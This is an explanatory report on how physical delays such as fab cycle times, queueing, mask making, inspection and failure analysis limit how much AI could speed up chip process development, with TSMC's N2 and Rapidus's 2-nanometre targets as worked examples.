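# Physical cycle times that limit how fast AI could accelerate chip process development

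## What does developing a chip process involve?

A chip process is the recipe a factory follows to turn blank silicon discs, called wafers, into working chips. It specifies which materials to lay down, in what order, at what temperature and on which machines. The leading manufacturers need five years or more to develop a new one. Their engineers propose a change, run wafers through the factory, find out what went wrong and try again. AI could plausibly do much of the proposing and some of the diagnosing. How much that would speed up development depends on how much of the time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for wafers, machines and tests.

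### From wafer to node

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern factories. Suppliers slice it from a cylindrical ingot and polish it until it is extremely smooth, according to ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Each wafer ends up carrying many identical chips. The factory, or fab, moves wafers from machine to machine in groups called lots, usually of up to 25 wafers.

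A fab builds chips in patterned layers on the surface of a wafer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, often from vapour, and coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. A machine then prints a pattern into the resist by projecting light from a mask, a plate that carries that layer's design. Developing the resist uncovers parts of the film, which plasma or liquid then etches away. The fab strips the remaining resist, cleans off residues, often polishes the surface flat, and checks the width and position of the lines. At some layers it also adds impurities such as boron or phosphorus. University of Vermont's *Chip fabrication* explains that these give regions of the silicon the properties they need to work as transistors. The fab then deposits the next film. A mask layer means one printed pattern and all its associated steps.

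The actual order is less regular than this, and there are many steps. A 16-megabit memory chip of the early 1990s already needed 19 masks and about 400 steps, including 73 etches and 158 measurements, according to Kiel University's *Process Integration*. EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, reproduces estimates from 2017 of 40 to 50 mask layers for a 28-nanometre chip and 80 to 85 for a 7-nanometre one. The estimate for 5 nanometres was about 100, unless fabs adopted extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which they since have. EUV prints finer patterns, so one exposure can replace several.

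The best recent count comes from Applied Materials, a large maker of chip equipment. Two of its managers, Chan and Chandrasekaran (2024), analysed a phone processor built on a 3-nanometre process and counted about 1,900 steps. Only about 300 of them left any material on the chip. The rest defined patterns, cleaned, polished, measured or inspected. Other counts are lower (the American industry association gave "up to 1,400" in 2021), partly because the chips differ and probably also because people disagree about what counts as one step. The exact number matters less here than the fact that a wafer has to go through the steps in order, since transistors, for example, must be built before they can be wired together. Going through all the steps takes weeks to months.

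A node is one generation of such a process. Examples include Intel's 18A and N2, from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker. People call N2 a "2-nanometre" process, but the number labels the generation and no longer measures any particular part of the transistor.

### The phases of development, and what N2 took

TSMC has described N2's progress year by year in its annual reports, so the phases can have rough dates.

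Work on a node starts with the choice of materials and transistor structure. TSMC has a corporate research group for very early ideas, whose horizon it described in 2019 as "beyond eight to ten years". That same year, it launched research and development of its N2 node. The big choice for N2 was to replace the fin-shaped transistors of earlier nodes with nanosheet transistors, which have thin ribbons of silicon stacked on top of each other, with the gate wrapped around each one.

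Choices at this point also determine how long every later trial takes, because they fix how many layers each wafer needs. Intel's 18A process, for example, delivers power through wires on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel reports that this cuts the number of masks by up to 44% and the number of steps by up to 42% at two of the lowest signal layers. The saving over the whole flow is smaller, because the wiring on the back needs its own layers.

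Next, engineers develop individual steps, such as an etch that removes the filler between two nanosheets without thinning the sheets. Much of this work needs only short-loop runs, which apply a few steps to otherwise plain wafers.

Integration combines the individual steps into a full flow that produces working circuits. This is difficult because a step that works well alone can damage what earlier steps built. TSMC said N2 entered its "technology development phase" in 2021 and described the work as designing test vehicles, making masks and running pilot wafers. A test vehicle is a chip designed for measurement rather than sale.

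Engineers then work on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In 2022 TSMC was setting up N2's baseline, a fixed version of the flow against which engineers compare each change, and had started yield learning and reliability evaluation. Major customers began checking their own circuit blocks in silicon that year. According to TSMC's *Operational Highlights* for 2023, N2 then moved into "yield enhancement". In parallel, engineers tested whether working chips would keep working after years of heat and voltage. TSMC listed reliability qualification, the formal version of that test, among N2's activities for 2025.

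First production overlapped with all this. In 2024 TSMC received the first customer tape-out (a finished product design ready for mask making) for N2. It also worked on yield for risk production, in which customer wafers are made before the process is fully proven. TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025) puts that run at 5,000 wafers, citing a Taiwanese newspaper.

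The last phase is transfer to a volume fab, where different staff must reproduce the result on different machines. TSMC established N2 facilities in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung during 2024, before development had ended, and began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. eeNews Europe points out that TSMC tied its claim of volume production to two named fabs, which makes it more specific than most "2-nanometre" announcements.

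So N2 took about six years from launch to volume production, and about four from the start of full technology development. The annual reports don't give enough detail to assign a number of months to each phase. For 2019, TSMC described its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre work in nearly identical words (baseline setup, yield learning, transistor and wiring performance, reliability evaluation), although the 5-nanometre process reached risk production that year and the 3-nanometre one was three years from volume production. The phases are better understood as overlapping efforts, with the emphasis shifting from one to the next.

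"Volume production" is a loose term too. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* dates Intel's start on 18A to November 2025, a month before TSMC's on N2. But Intel started on its development lines in Oregon rather than in its Arizona volume fab, while TSMC started in two volume fabs at once. The dates mark different events, so they are not a like-for-like comparison of the two companies' speed.

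The development of successive nodes also overlaps. TSMC started developing A14, its next full generation after N2, in 2023, two years before N2 entered production. 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October 2026 earnings call, that TSMC expects risk production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. A14 would then take about five years, if "started development" in 2023 means roughly what "launched" meant for N2 in 2019. New generations reach volume production about every three years (N3 in 2022, N2 in 2025 and A14 expected in 2028). A company could shorten that interval by running more development programmes in parallel, without making any of them faster. Anyone who claims that AI will "double the pace" of chip progress therefore needs to specify whether they mean the interval between nodes or the time each node takes.

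### The learning cycle

Inside these phases the same loop recurs many times. A learning cycle is one round of it, and it has five parts:

- Deciding: engineers choose which change to try next, and on how many wafers.
- Making masks: if the change alters a pattern, a mask shop has to write the new pattern with electron beams, inspect the plate and repair it. A new temperature or gas mixture needs no new mask, and the cycle skips this part.
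- Running wafers: the lot passes through the full flow, or through a short loop if that is enough to answer the question.
- Measuring: machines look for defects and check dimensions along the way, and electrical probes test the circuits once there is something to test. KLA, which makes such machines, notes that the defects are often smaller than 10 nanometres.
- Diagnosing: engineers work back from a failure to its cause. Some of this is reasoning over data, and some is laboratory work, such as cutting a chip open and putting the slice under an electron microscope.

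Deciding is almost all thought. Diagnosing is partly thought. The other three parts are mostly physical work, though good planning can trim them.

If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of a cycle, removing all of it makes the cycle at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. For illustration, the maximum speedup would be a factor of 1.25 if *f* were 20%, and 2 if *f* were 50%. A programme's total time is roughly the number of cycles multiplied by the length of each, so better thinking can also shorten the programme by reducing the number of cycles. An engineer who guesses the cause of a problem correctly on the second attempt avoids the further wafer runs that a weaker guesser would have needed. Engineers can also split a lot and try several versions of a step on different wafers in one trip through the fab.

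Engineers still can't detect some problems until the wafer has gone through many more steps. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that at step 300 of a 1,900-step flow, engineers shorten a cleaning step because the liquid has been eating into the silicon. The silicon is now intact, but the shorter clean leaves a trace of residue too thin for the inspection machine to detect. About 600 steps later, the fab fills a tiny hole with metal to make a contact to the transistor. The metal does not stick where the residue lies, so a void forms at the bottom of the hole, where the metal hides it from cameras. The first real sign of the problem comes later still, when enough wiring is in place to test the contact with a probe and no current gets through.

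A very good engineer or model might suspect the residue in advance and test for it with a short loop containing only the clean and the metal fill. But that requires knowing which of the many later steps to worry about. When nobody knows, engineers have to run the whole flow to find out. Defects can also hide each other. If the void kills every chip, a second fault further along the same circuit stays invisible until someone fixes the first. That makes the two cycles serial, meaning the second cannot usefully begin until the first has produced its result.

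Even if thinking took no time, developing a chip process would still involve physical delays. A film grows only as fast as its chemistry allows, and a stress test for slow wear has to last long enough for wear to occur. Other delays are partly choices, even though they look physical. Wafers wait in front of busy machines because the fab's owner would rather keep the machines fully used than move wafers through quickly, and an owner with other priorities could choose differently.

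### A better process is not the same as more chips

Developing a process is separate from expanding output, and the two have different limits. Development ends with a working recipe, which expansion then runs on more wafers by adding buildings, machines and staff.

TSMC is currently developing new processes and expanding capacity, both on a large scale. A14 is process development. The company's new fabs for N3, a process in volume production since 2022, are almost purely expansion. 张 lists one in Tainan due to start production in the first half of 2027, another there a year later, and one in Arizona due in the third quarter of 2027. Their opening dates depend on construction and equipment rather than a new kind of transistor, so a breakthrough on A14 would not make them open sooner. TSMC also budgets far more for expansion. It spent NT$246 billion, a little under $8 billion, on research and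 development in 2025, while its planned capital spending for 2026, most of which buys capacity, is $60 billion to $64 billion.

A finished process can therefore exist for some time before it adds much to the supply of chips. N2 made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, three quarters after volume production began, and the company expects the N2 family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027.

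Improving yield, the share of chips that work, is part of both developing a new process and refining one already in production. TSMC divides its research along similar lines, with central teams developing new processes and teams at individual fabs improving existing ones. If engineers raise yield from 60% to 80%, the same fab can produce a third more working chips without new machines. Raising yield depends less on construction than any other way AI might increase chip output, but once 95% of chips work, reaching 100% would add only about 5% more.

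## Why does a wafer spend months in the fab, and how short could that be?

A learning cycle that needs a full-flow run can't be shorter than one trip through the fab. At the leading edge that trip takes about three to four months, and the wafer spends most of it waiting for machines. Fabs can cut the wait sharply, and already do for a few priority lots, but this reduces output or requires extra machines. The processing itself takes weeks, and different machines and smaller lots could shorten that too.

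### The published figures

The US Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that making a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and final testing can add six weeks, but process engineers can usually skip those steps because they can probe circuits on the wafer. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, who has benchmarked fabs since the 1990s, prefers to count days per mask layer. In 2017 he put the average at 1 to 1.5 days and the best fabs at 0.8. EmbeddedRelated quotes these figures, along with a Berkeley survey that measured 1.4 to 2.8 days per layer at five fabs in 1999 and 2000.

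The most ambitious figures come from Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing to make 2-nanometre chips. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company told a chip conference that 120 days is typical for such a process. It promised 50 days on its own line and 15 for hot lots, which get priority over all others.

The table converts these figures to a common basis, a wafer with 80 mask layers.

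| Figure | Total days | Days per layer | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association, advanced processes | 98–140 | 1.2–1.75 | Trade body's round figure |
| Leachman, average fab | 80–120 | 1–1.5 | Expert's summary |
| Leachman, best fabs | 64 | 0.8 | Expert's summary |
| Berkeley survey, 1999–2000 | 112–224 | 1.4–2.8 | Measurement, on much older processes |
| Rapidus, "typical" | 120 | 1.5 | Company's description of its rivals |
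| Rapidus, ordinary lots | 50 | 0.6 | Company target |
| Rapidus, hot lots | 15 | 0.2 | Company target |

The figures for ordinary production agree fairly well. Rapidus has an interest in making its rivals look slow, but its figure of 120 days is near the middle of the association's range and at the top of Leachman's. If anything, Leachman's range looks optimistic. The association's 12-week average for a 28-nanometre chip with 40 to 50 layers is equivalent to 1.7 to 2.1 days per layer, and an engineer then at Qualcomm gave 1.5 to 2 days in 2019. The association was writing during a chip shortage, when fabs were unusually full and therefore slower.

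Fabs complete each layer faster than they did decades ago, but the number of layers has increased by more than the speed has. MOS Technology's 6502 processor of 1975 had seven masks and took two to eight weeks to make, or at least two days per layer. A modern fab completes each layer somewhat faster than that, but a wafer now has more than ten times as many layers.

### Why wafers wait

The usual measure of waiting is the X-factor, cycle time divided by raw process time. At an X-factor of 3, a lot waits or travels for two hours for every hour it spends on a machine, according to FabTime (2007), the newsletter of a company that sells cycle-time software.

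Little's law links this waiting to the number of wafers in the fab:

wafers in the fab = wafers finished per day × cycle time in days

Rapidus plans to start 25,000 wafers a month. By Little's law, its fab would hold about 100,000 unfinished wafers at a cycle time of 120 days and about 42,000 at 50 days. Managers can also use the law to estimate the X-factor (cycle time divided by processing time) without timing anything. They divide the number of lots in the fab by the number on machines at that moment.

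Little's law holds whatever the cause of the delay. To see the cause, consider a single machine. If lots arrived exactly on schedule and each took exactly the same time, the machine could be busy 99% of the time without a queue ever forming. In a real fab, lots arrive in clumps, machines break down, and some recipes take longer than others. Time that the machine loses while no lot is there is gone for good, so a busy machine has little spare time in which to work off the next clump. The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the resulting wait in 1961:

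wait ≈ ((ca² + cs²) / 2) × (u / (1 − u)) × process time

Here *u* is utilisation, the fraction of available time the machine is busy. The terms *ca* and *cs* measure how irregular the arrivals and the process times are. Each is a standard deviation divided by a mean, so 0 means no variation and 1 means roughly the variation of purely random arrivals. When both are 1, the first factor equals 1, and the average wait, measured in process times, depends only on utilisation. It is 2.3 process times at 70% utilisation and 9 at 90%.

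Fabs are better off than this suggests, because they usually have several identical machines for a step, and a lot can take whichever comes free first. A standard extension of Kingman's formula covers that case. These are the waits, in process times, with both variabilities still at 1:

| Utilisation | One machine | Five identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.6 |
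| 90% | 9 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 3.5 |

A development line may own only one or two machines of some types, and such a line needs much more slack than a volume fab to move wafers equally fast.

On these numbers, a big fab running at 90% should have an X-factor of about 2.5. A range of 3 to 5 is more realistic, mainly because real variability is often above 1. A breakdown has the same effect as one very long process time, and IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) lists production equipment that misses its reliability and availability targets among the industry's main problems. Each lot also returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, so lots that bunch up at one machine can arrive together again on a later visit.

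The formula shows two ways to shorten the wait. The first is to lower utilisation. Going from 90% to 70% cuts the single-machine wait from 9 process times to 2.3, but it also cuts output by 22%, and restoring that output would take 29% more machines of that type. The second is to make the flow more regular. If *ca* and *cs* both fell from 1 to 0.5, the wait at 90% utilisation would also fall to about 2.3 process times, with no loss of output. Good scheduling and well-timed maintenance make the flow more regular, and AI could plausibly help with both. It couldn't remove all the irregularity, because some breakdowns come without warning and development lots are inherently irregular, since engineers stop them to inspect them and change the recipe along the way.

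### An 80-layer wafer

An 80-layer wafer takes 120 days at 1.5 days per layer and 64 days at 0.8 days per layer, the pace of the best fabs Leachman studied.

If the X-factor of the 120-day fab is between 3 and 5, its raw process time is between 24 and 40 days. Removing every queue would get wafers through three to five times as fast, a bigger gain than most proposals for speeding up development could offer. But even 24 days is well above the 15 days that Rapidus promises for hot lots. Even absolute priority would not get a normal lot through a conventional fab like this in 15 days, so Rapidus would also have to shorten the raw process time.

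Rapidus's targets of 15 days for hot lots and 50 days for ordinary lots also suggest that it is relying mostly on faster processing, with its ordinary wafers waiting about as long, relative to their time on machines, as wafers in other fabs. FabTime says that lots carried by hand from machine to machine take about 1.2 times the raw process time. If Rapidus's hot lots did equally well, 15 days would imply a raw process time of 12.5 days. Ordinary lots at 50 days would then have an X-factor of 4, which is a normal amount of queueing.

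### Hot lots and held machines

A hot lot goes to the front of each queue. In the 120-day fab, a hot lot that took 1.2 times its raw process time would finish in 29 to 48 days.

Jumping the queue doesn't achieve this, because the hot lot still has to wait for the machine to finish the lot it is working on. In the earlier example of a single machine that is busy 90% of the time, if 5% of lots are hot, a hot lot waits about 0.9 process times and an ordinary one waits 9.4 instead of 9. If half of the lots are hot, the hot ones wait 1.6 process times and the others 16.4. The average over all lots stays at 9 in both cases because priority only moves waiting from some lots to others, so a fab can't reduce the average wait by making every lot hot.

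To get from there to 1.2 times raw process time, a fab has to hold machines, leaving each one empty shortly before the hot lot arrives so that the lot can start at once. This reduces output. Suppose the fab holds a lithography scanner for half an hour before each of 80 exposures, or 40 hours in total. A scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour could have made 8,000 exposures in that time, enough for 100 finished wafers. *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, by the analyst firm Futurum, puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000. One hot lot would then cost $2 million to $3 million in lost sales, if scanners are the bottleneck and the fab could have sold the wafers. Holding machines with spare capacity costs almost nothing.

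That is a lot to spend on 25 wafers, but it is worthwhile when a development programme's next decision depends on them. TSMC spends more than $20 million a day on research and development, so saving two or three months on those lots is worth far more than the lost sales. The main limit is how many lots a fab can hand-carry at once. FabTime warns that with more than one or two, their cycle time will probably rise above 1.2 times the raw process time, because they begin to get in each other's way.

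### Batches and single wafers

Some machines process many wafers together. A furnace may take four lots at once and heat them slowly, and wet benches dip whole lots into acid baths. Batching makes good use of an expensive machine but slows the wafers down. If one lot an hour arrives at a four-lot furnace that starts only when full, the first lot waits three hours for the fourth to arrive. After the run, all four lots reach the next machine together, which raises *ca* there.

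Fabs can start a furnace partly empty. FabTime generally favours starting a free machine with whatever is waiting. But an Intel engineer wrote to its newsletter that, in his experience at an assembly plant, small batches used up too much capacity and reduced output.

A more radical option is to get rid of the batch machines. Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture of Hitachi and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, did this in the early 2000s at a fab in Japan that processed every wafer individually. *Single-Wafer Technology in a 300-mm Wafer Fab*, by Ikeda, Nemoto and Funabashi, describes how the company's engineers replaced a furnace anneal of 10 to 20 minutes with a 20-second one at about the same temperature. They also developed a cleaning chemistry that cut etching time to a tenth of what the batch version took. The fab demonstrated a cycle time of 0.25 days per layer on a 180-nanometre process.

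Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* gives Trecenti's record as a 25-layer chip in 5.8 days, which is slightly faster still. It quotes Dean Strausl, the head of an electronics supply-chain association, who shared the industry's belief that a cycle time of 90 to 120 days was as fixed as the laws of physics until he saw the fab. But the magazine gives Trecenti's general pace as 1.0 day per layer, about four times slower than the record. Single-wafer machines shortened the processing and made very fast lots possible, but they didn't eliminate the queues.

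Trecenti is the best evidence that Rapidus's targets are possible. At Trecenti's record pace, 80 layers would take 19 days, and at its general pace they would take 80 days. Rapidus is promising 15 and 50 days, so it would have to beat both paces on a far more demanding process. Converting by layer is crude but probably not absurd, because the number of steps per layer has changed little. It was about 21 for the 16-megabit memory chip of the early 1990s, and it is about 24 for a 3-nanometre chip if the 1,900 steps that Chan and Chandrasekaran counted are spread over 80 layers.

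Single-wafer processing has drawbacks. Each machine handles fewer wafers an hour than a batch machine, so the fab needs more of them. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* adds that the machines are more complex and expensive, and that lower throughput could even lengthen production cycles. Existing fabs would also have to characterise each changed step again, which Semiconductor Digest gave as one reason large foundries were stuck with batch tools. The change can also affect other steps. At Trecenti, wafers no longer picked up a film on their backs in the furnace that had partly protected them from plasma damage, so engineers had to retune every plasma step.

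### What Rapidus has achieved so far

*The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a slide deck by a Rapidus executive, shows a simulation that Atsuyoshi Koike, now the company's chief executive, published in 2000, before Rapidus existed. The simulation predicted that moving from mixed to pure single-wafer processing would cut cycle time by 40%, or by 60% if lots also shrank from 25 wafers to 13. Rapidus's forecast of going from 120 days to 50 is a 58% cut. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the target is based more on a model than on measurements from a 2-nanometre line.

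Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and had working transistors by 10 July, 24 days later, according to the dates in Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025). The article's text says 12 days, which doesn't fit its own dates. But engineers can test single transistors long before a wafer has all its wiring, and nothing in the announcement indicates that the lot went through the full process.

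In April 2026, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について*, a progress update from Japan's economy ministry (METI), reported that Rapidus's 2-nanometre development was on plan and that the company had released an early design kit for customers in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, the company still hadn't published a yield figure by the summer, and its public claims went no further than the electrical behaviour of prototype transistors.

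The news since then has been worse. In November, 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Rapidus had not yet made a working SRAM cell. SRAM is the fast memory inside processors, and it is a hard early test of a process because each cell needs several tiny, closely matched transistors. Rapidus had planned to have a working cell by the summer, so if the report is right, it is at least several months late. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) also describes going from working transistors to working memory cells as much harder than getting the transistors to work.

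Rapidus told EconoTimes that its schedule stands and that the details of its development are confidential (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Its president said volume production would start at the end of 2027 or in early 2028 (DIGITIMES, *Rapidus社長明確表態 2奈米晶片最快2027年底量產*, 2026). In December, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Rapidus will make only standard chips at first, and that high-performance chips for data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. The reported reason was a more complex design kit, so this delay has little to do with how fast wafers move through the fab.

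There is no public evidence yet that Rapidus has run a full 2-nanometre flow in 50 days, let alone 15. The SRAM trouble is harder to interpret. About 16 months passed between the first working transistors and the Bloomberg report, enough time for nearly ten consecutive 50-day cycles or four 120-day cycles. Either Rapidus's cycles have been slower than its target, or many fast cycles weren't enough to solve the SRAM problem.

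### How fast could a wafer go?

Exposure takes little of the time a wafer spends in the fab. At 200 wafers an hour, a scanner finishes a 25-wafer lot in under eight minutes, so 80 exposures take about ten hours. Scanners limit how many wafers a fab can make, because they are so expensive that owners buy as few as they can, but they would hardly slow a lot that never had to wait.

Deposition and heating are harder to speed up. Atomic layer deposition, which fabs use for the thinnest and most even films, adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre per cycle of gases, and each cycle takes several seconds. A 10-nanometre film needs about 100 cycles, or around ten minutes. Engineers can shorten the gas pulses, but if the pulses are too short, the gas doesn't reach the bottom of narrow holes.

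Heat speeds up most reactions, often steeply. The rate grows as exp(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the reaction's activation energy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is absolute temperature. For an activation energy of 2 electronvolts, about right for growing a thin oxide on silicon, going from 900°C to 1,000°C makes the reaction nearly five times as fast. This helps explain why a short, hot process can replace a long furnace run. But heat also spreads dopants out of position, and once metal wiring is on the wafer, temperatures generally have to stay below about 400°C, so many of the later steps can't be sped up this way.

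Wafers spend much of what fabs count as processing time waiting for the rest of their lot. Suppose a step takes three minutes per wafer on a machine with four chambers. A lot of 25 wafers needs seven rounds, or 21 minutes, and each wafer waits for 18 of them. The raw process time includes all 21 minutes. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 24 to 40 days for 1,900 steps, or 18 to 30 minutes per step. Rapidus's 15 days would allow about 11 minutes per step, including transport, which looks physically plausible for a small lot on single-wafer machines.

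With a lot of four wafers, the same step would take three minutes. If the average step took three to six minutes, 1,900 of them would take four to eight days, so about a week is a reasonable guess at the minimum for a few wafers that never wait. The real average depends on recipes that chipmakers keep secret, and the estimate leaves out stops to measure the wafers. Small lots also have a drawback in development, because engineers can compare at most four versions of a step with four wafers, while with 25 they can compare many more or repeat each one.

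### Masks

Experiments that change a pattern also have to wait for new masks. Computers first correct the design for the distortions of printing, which can take days and is one step that more computing power shortens. A modern multi-beam writer then takes about ten hours to write each of the densest masks. With inspection and repair, a difficult mask may take a week or two altogether, and a simple one a few days. These figures are rough and vary with how busy the mask shop is.

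Writing a full set of masks for a new test chip takes longer. If all 80 masks took ten hours each, one mask writer would need 33 days, although many of the masks are simpler and a large mask shop has several writers. Most of this time needn't delay the wafers. The fab needs only the first mask to begin, and in a 120-day run it won't need the last ones for months, so the mask shop can work just ahead of the lot. A change to a single wiring layer can take even less time if the fab has kept some wafers waiting just before that layer. Chipmakers already store half-finished wafers for commercial reasons. Pericom, for example, told investors it could turn such wafers into finished products in as little as five weeks.

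Processing wafers faster would use up this slack. In a 15-day run, the fab would need more than five new masks a day, which would occupy at least two mask writers around the clock for that one design. A company that cut its cycle time that far would also have to make masks faster, or its wafers would sit waiting for them.

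## How long does it take to find out what went wrong on a wafer?

Tracing a failed circuit to its physical cause usually takes a few days to a few weeks. The hands-on work probably takes about a day, and most of the remaining time is spent waiting for instruments and looking in the wrong place. AI can reduce the number of wrong guesses, and a chipmaker can shorten the wait by buying more instruments. But a longer delay often comes before anyone starts looking, because many defects don't show up until the wafer has spent more weeks in the fab.

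Take the earlier example of a shortened clean at step 300 of 1,900, which leaves a residue that causes a void under a metal contact about 600 steps later. In a fab with a cycle time of 120 days, the residue forms on about day 19 and the void on about day 57. Engineers have several chances to notice, in roughly this order:

| Method | Time to a result | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
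| Optical inspection | Minutes to an hour per wafer | Particles and pattern faults near the surface | Buried, very small or very thin faults |
| Dimension measurement | Minutes per wafer | Widths, heights and alignment | Isolated defects |
| Electron-beam inspection | Up to two hours for a small part of a wafer | Tiny surface faults and some broken connections | Anything outside the scanned area |
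| Electrical test structures | Minutes to hours per wafer | Whether a type of contact, wire or transistor works | The exact location and the cause |
| Final wafer test | Hours per wafer | Which chips fail, and on which test | The physical cause |
| Diagnosis from test data | Minutes to hours of computing | Likely locations of the fault | The physical cause |
| Physical failure analysis | A day to several weeks per case | The defect itself | Anything outside the slice |

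The times for electrical tests and diagnosis are rough and depend heavily on the chip.

### Light between the steps

An optical inspection machine compares each chip on the wafer with its neighbours and flags any difference. Applied Materials' *Enlight® 2 Optical Inspection* lists a speed of up to 27 wafers an hour. KLA's more sensitive machines take about an hour per wafer, according to Environmental Expert's *Wafer Defect Inspection and Review Systems*.

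These machines can detect some defects far smaller than the wavelength of their light, because a defect can scatter light even when it is too small to show up as a shape. But a particle that small scatters light in proportion to the sixth power of its diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters only 1/64 as much. Residue a few atoms thick barely changes the light, so the inspection on day 19 finds nothing.

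Measuring dimensions wouldn't help either. Engineers measure individual lines with an electron microscope, or infer their shape from how a patch of identical lines reflects different wavelengths. The reflection averages over the whole patch, so it reveals a drifting etch but not one bad contact. The reflection method also has to be calibrated against reference measurements, which failure labs get by cutting samples open, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Pressure Builds On Failure Analysis Labs*. When the process changes, this fast method may have to wait for new reference measurements, which take longer.

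### How much of a wafer can an electron beam cover?

Electron beams resolve much finer detail than light and can also reveal some buried faults through voltage contrast. The beam leaves charge on each contact, which normally drains into the silicon. If a void has cut off the contact, the charge can't drain, and the contact looks brighter or darker than its neighbours. A scan just after the metal fill could detect the void on day 57, rather than on about day 120, when the finished wafer is tested. That would save about 63 days, more than most failure labs could save by working faster.

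The problem is speed. Eberle, Schalek and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy*, estimated that one beam would need about a year to image a whole 300-millimetre wafer. The calculation is simple:

time = wafer area / (pixel size² × pixels per second)

The wafer's area is about 70,700 square millimetres. Imaging it with pixels 10 nanometres wide takes 7 × 10¹⁴ pixels, or about 410 days at 20 million pixels a second. An executive at the inspection and software company PDF Solutions says in Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam Inspection Proves Essential For Advanced Nodes* that leading-edge fabs won't hold a production wafer for more than about two hours between steps. The table applies the formula to several cases, including a 61-beam microscope that Eberle and colleagues ran at up to 450 million pixels a second.

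| Beams | Pixel size | Pixels per second | Whole wafer | Share covered in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 nm | 20 million | 4 days | 2% |
| 1 | 10 nm | 20 million | 410 days | 0.02% |
| 61 | 10 nm | 450 million | 18 days | 0.5% |
| 61 | 3.8 nm | 450 million | 126 days | 0.07% |

Pixel size explains why published estimates differ so much. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-Beam's Role Grows For Finding IC Defects* reports a fab manager's guess that scanning one square centimetre would take close to a week, which fits pixels of about 3 nanometres scanned at 20 million a second. The same outlet also gives an estimate of "many hours or even days" for a whole wafer, which would require much coarser pixels or a much faster scan.

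Scanning faster makes the image noisier, because fewer electrons hit each pixel and the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of their number. A higher beam current can compensate, but electrons repel each other, so the beam spreads into a larger spot. Higher beam energies give a clearer picture but can damage the chip. Toolmakers therefore add beams. ASML (2022) announced a 25-beam inspection machine with up to 15 times the throughput of single-beam machines, but fitting the 410-day scan into two hours would require a speedup of about 4,900 times.

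A better approach is to skip most of the wafer. PDF Solutions uses the chip's design to direct the electron beam to contacts and other places likely to have defects. Semiconductor Engineering's *Full Wafer Inspection for Voltage Contrast Systematic Defects Using High-Throughput Point Scan* describes reading a single pixel at each of these spots instead of taking an image. AI could plausibly help a lot by predicting which spots are most likely to fail. The savings depend on accurate predictions, because the beam doesn't inspect the rest of the wafer.

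### From a failed test to a suspect

If nobody scans the contacts, the first sign of a bad one comes from test structures, simple circuits that usually sit in the narrow strips between chips. One common design connects thousands of contacts in a row. Once the first wiring is in place, engineers touch a probe to each end and try to run a current through the row, which a single broken contact will stop. This test shows that contacts are failing, but not why.

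The final wafer test gives more detail. A tester feeds patterns of ones and zeros into each chip and compares the output with the correct answer. Software then traces each error back through the circuit to every point that could have caused it. Cortez and Jothi of Synopsys explain in *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning* that one failure can have hundreds of candidate locations. Pooling many failed chips narrows the list, because a real weakness in the process turns up repeatedly while most false candidates don't. Failures are easier to locate in memory because each failed bit has a known position, which is one reason engineers like to try a new process on SRAM first.

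Diagnosis from test data is almost entirely computation, and the reported gains are large. *Accelerating Failure Analysis through Scan Diagnosis and Defect‑Data Correlation* (October 2026) describes matching suspect locations with defects that inspection machines had recorded earlier. This cut the turnaround time of failure analysis by more than 80%, enough to shorten a five-day case to a day. Siemens, which sells diagnosis software, claims in *Scan diagnosis* that its own algorithms bring savings of up to 90%. Matching only helps when the earlier inspection recorded a defect, which it did not do in the example of the void.

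### Cutting the chip open

Engineers usually have to look at the defect to confirm a cause. They first power the failing chip and search for abnormal heat or faint light, or scan it with a laser and watch for a change in current. This narrows the search to a few micrometres. If necessary, they then touch tiny probes to individual wires or transistors.

The next step is sample preparation. Thermo Fisher's *Unlocking TEM preparation precision, efficiency, and robustness* describes how a focused ion beam cuts a trench around the suspect spot and frees a small chunk of the chip. The machine welds the chunk to a needle, lifts it out, attaches it to a holder and thins it. Thermo Fisher has automated these steps down to a thickness of about 100 nanometres, but in its demonstration a person did the final polishing. Finished samples are commonly about 35 nanometres thick. Neighbouring transistor gates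 on a leading-edge chip are about 50 nanometres apart, so a thicker slice would show two gates on top of each other.

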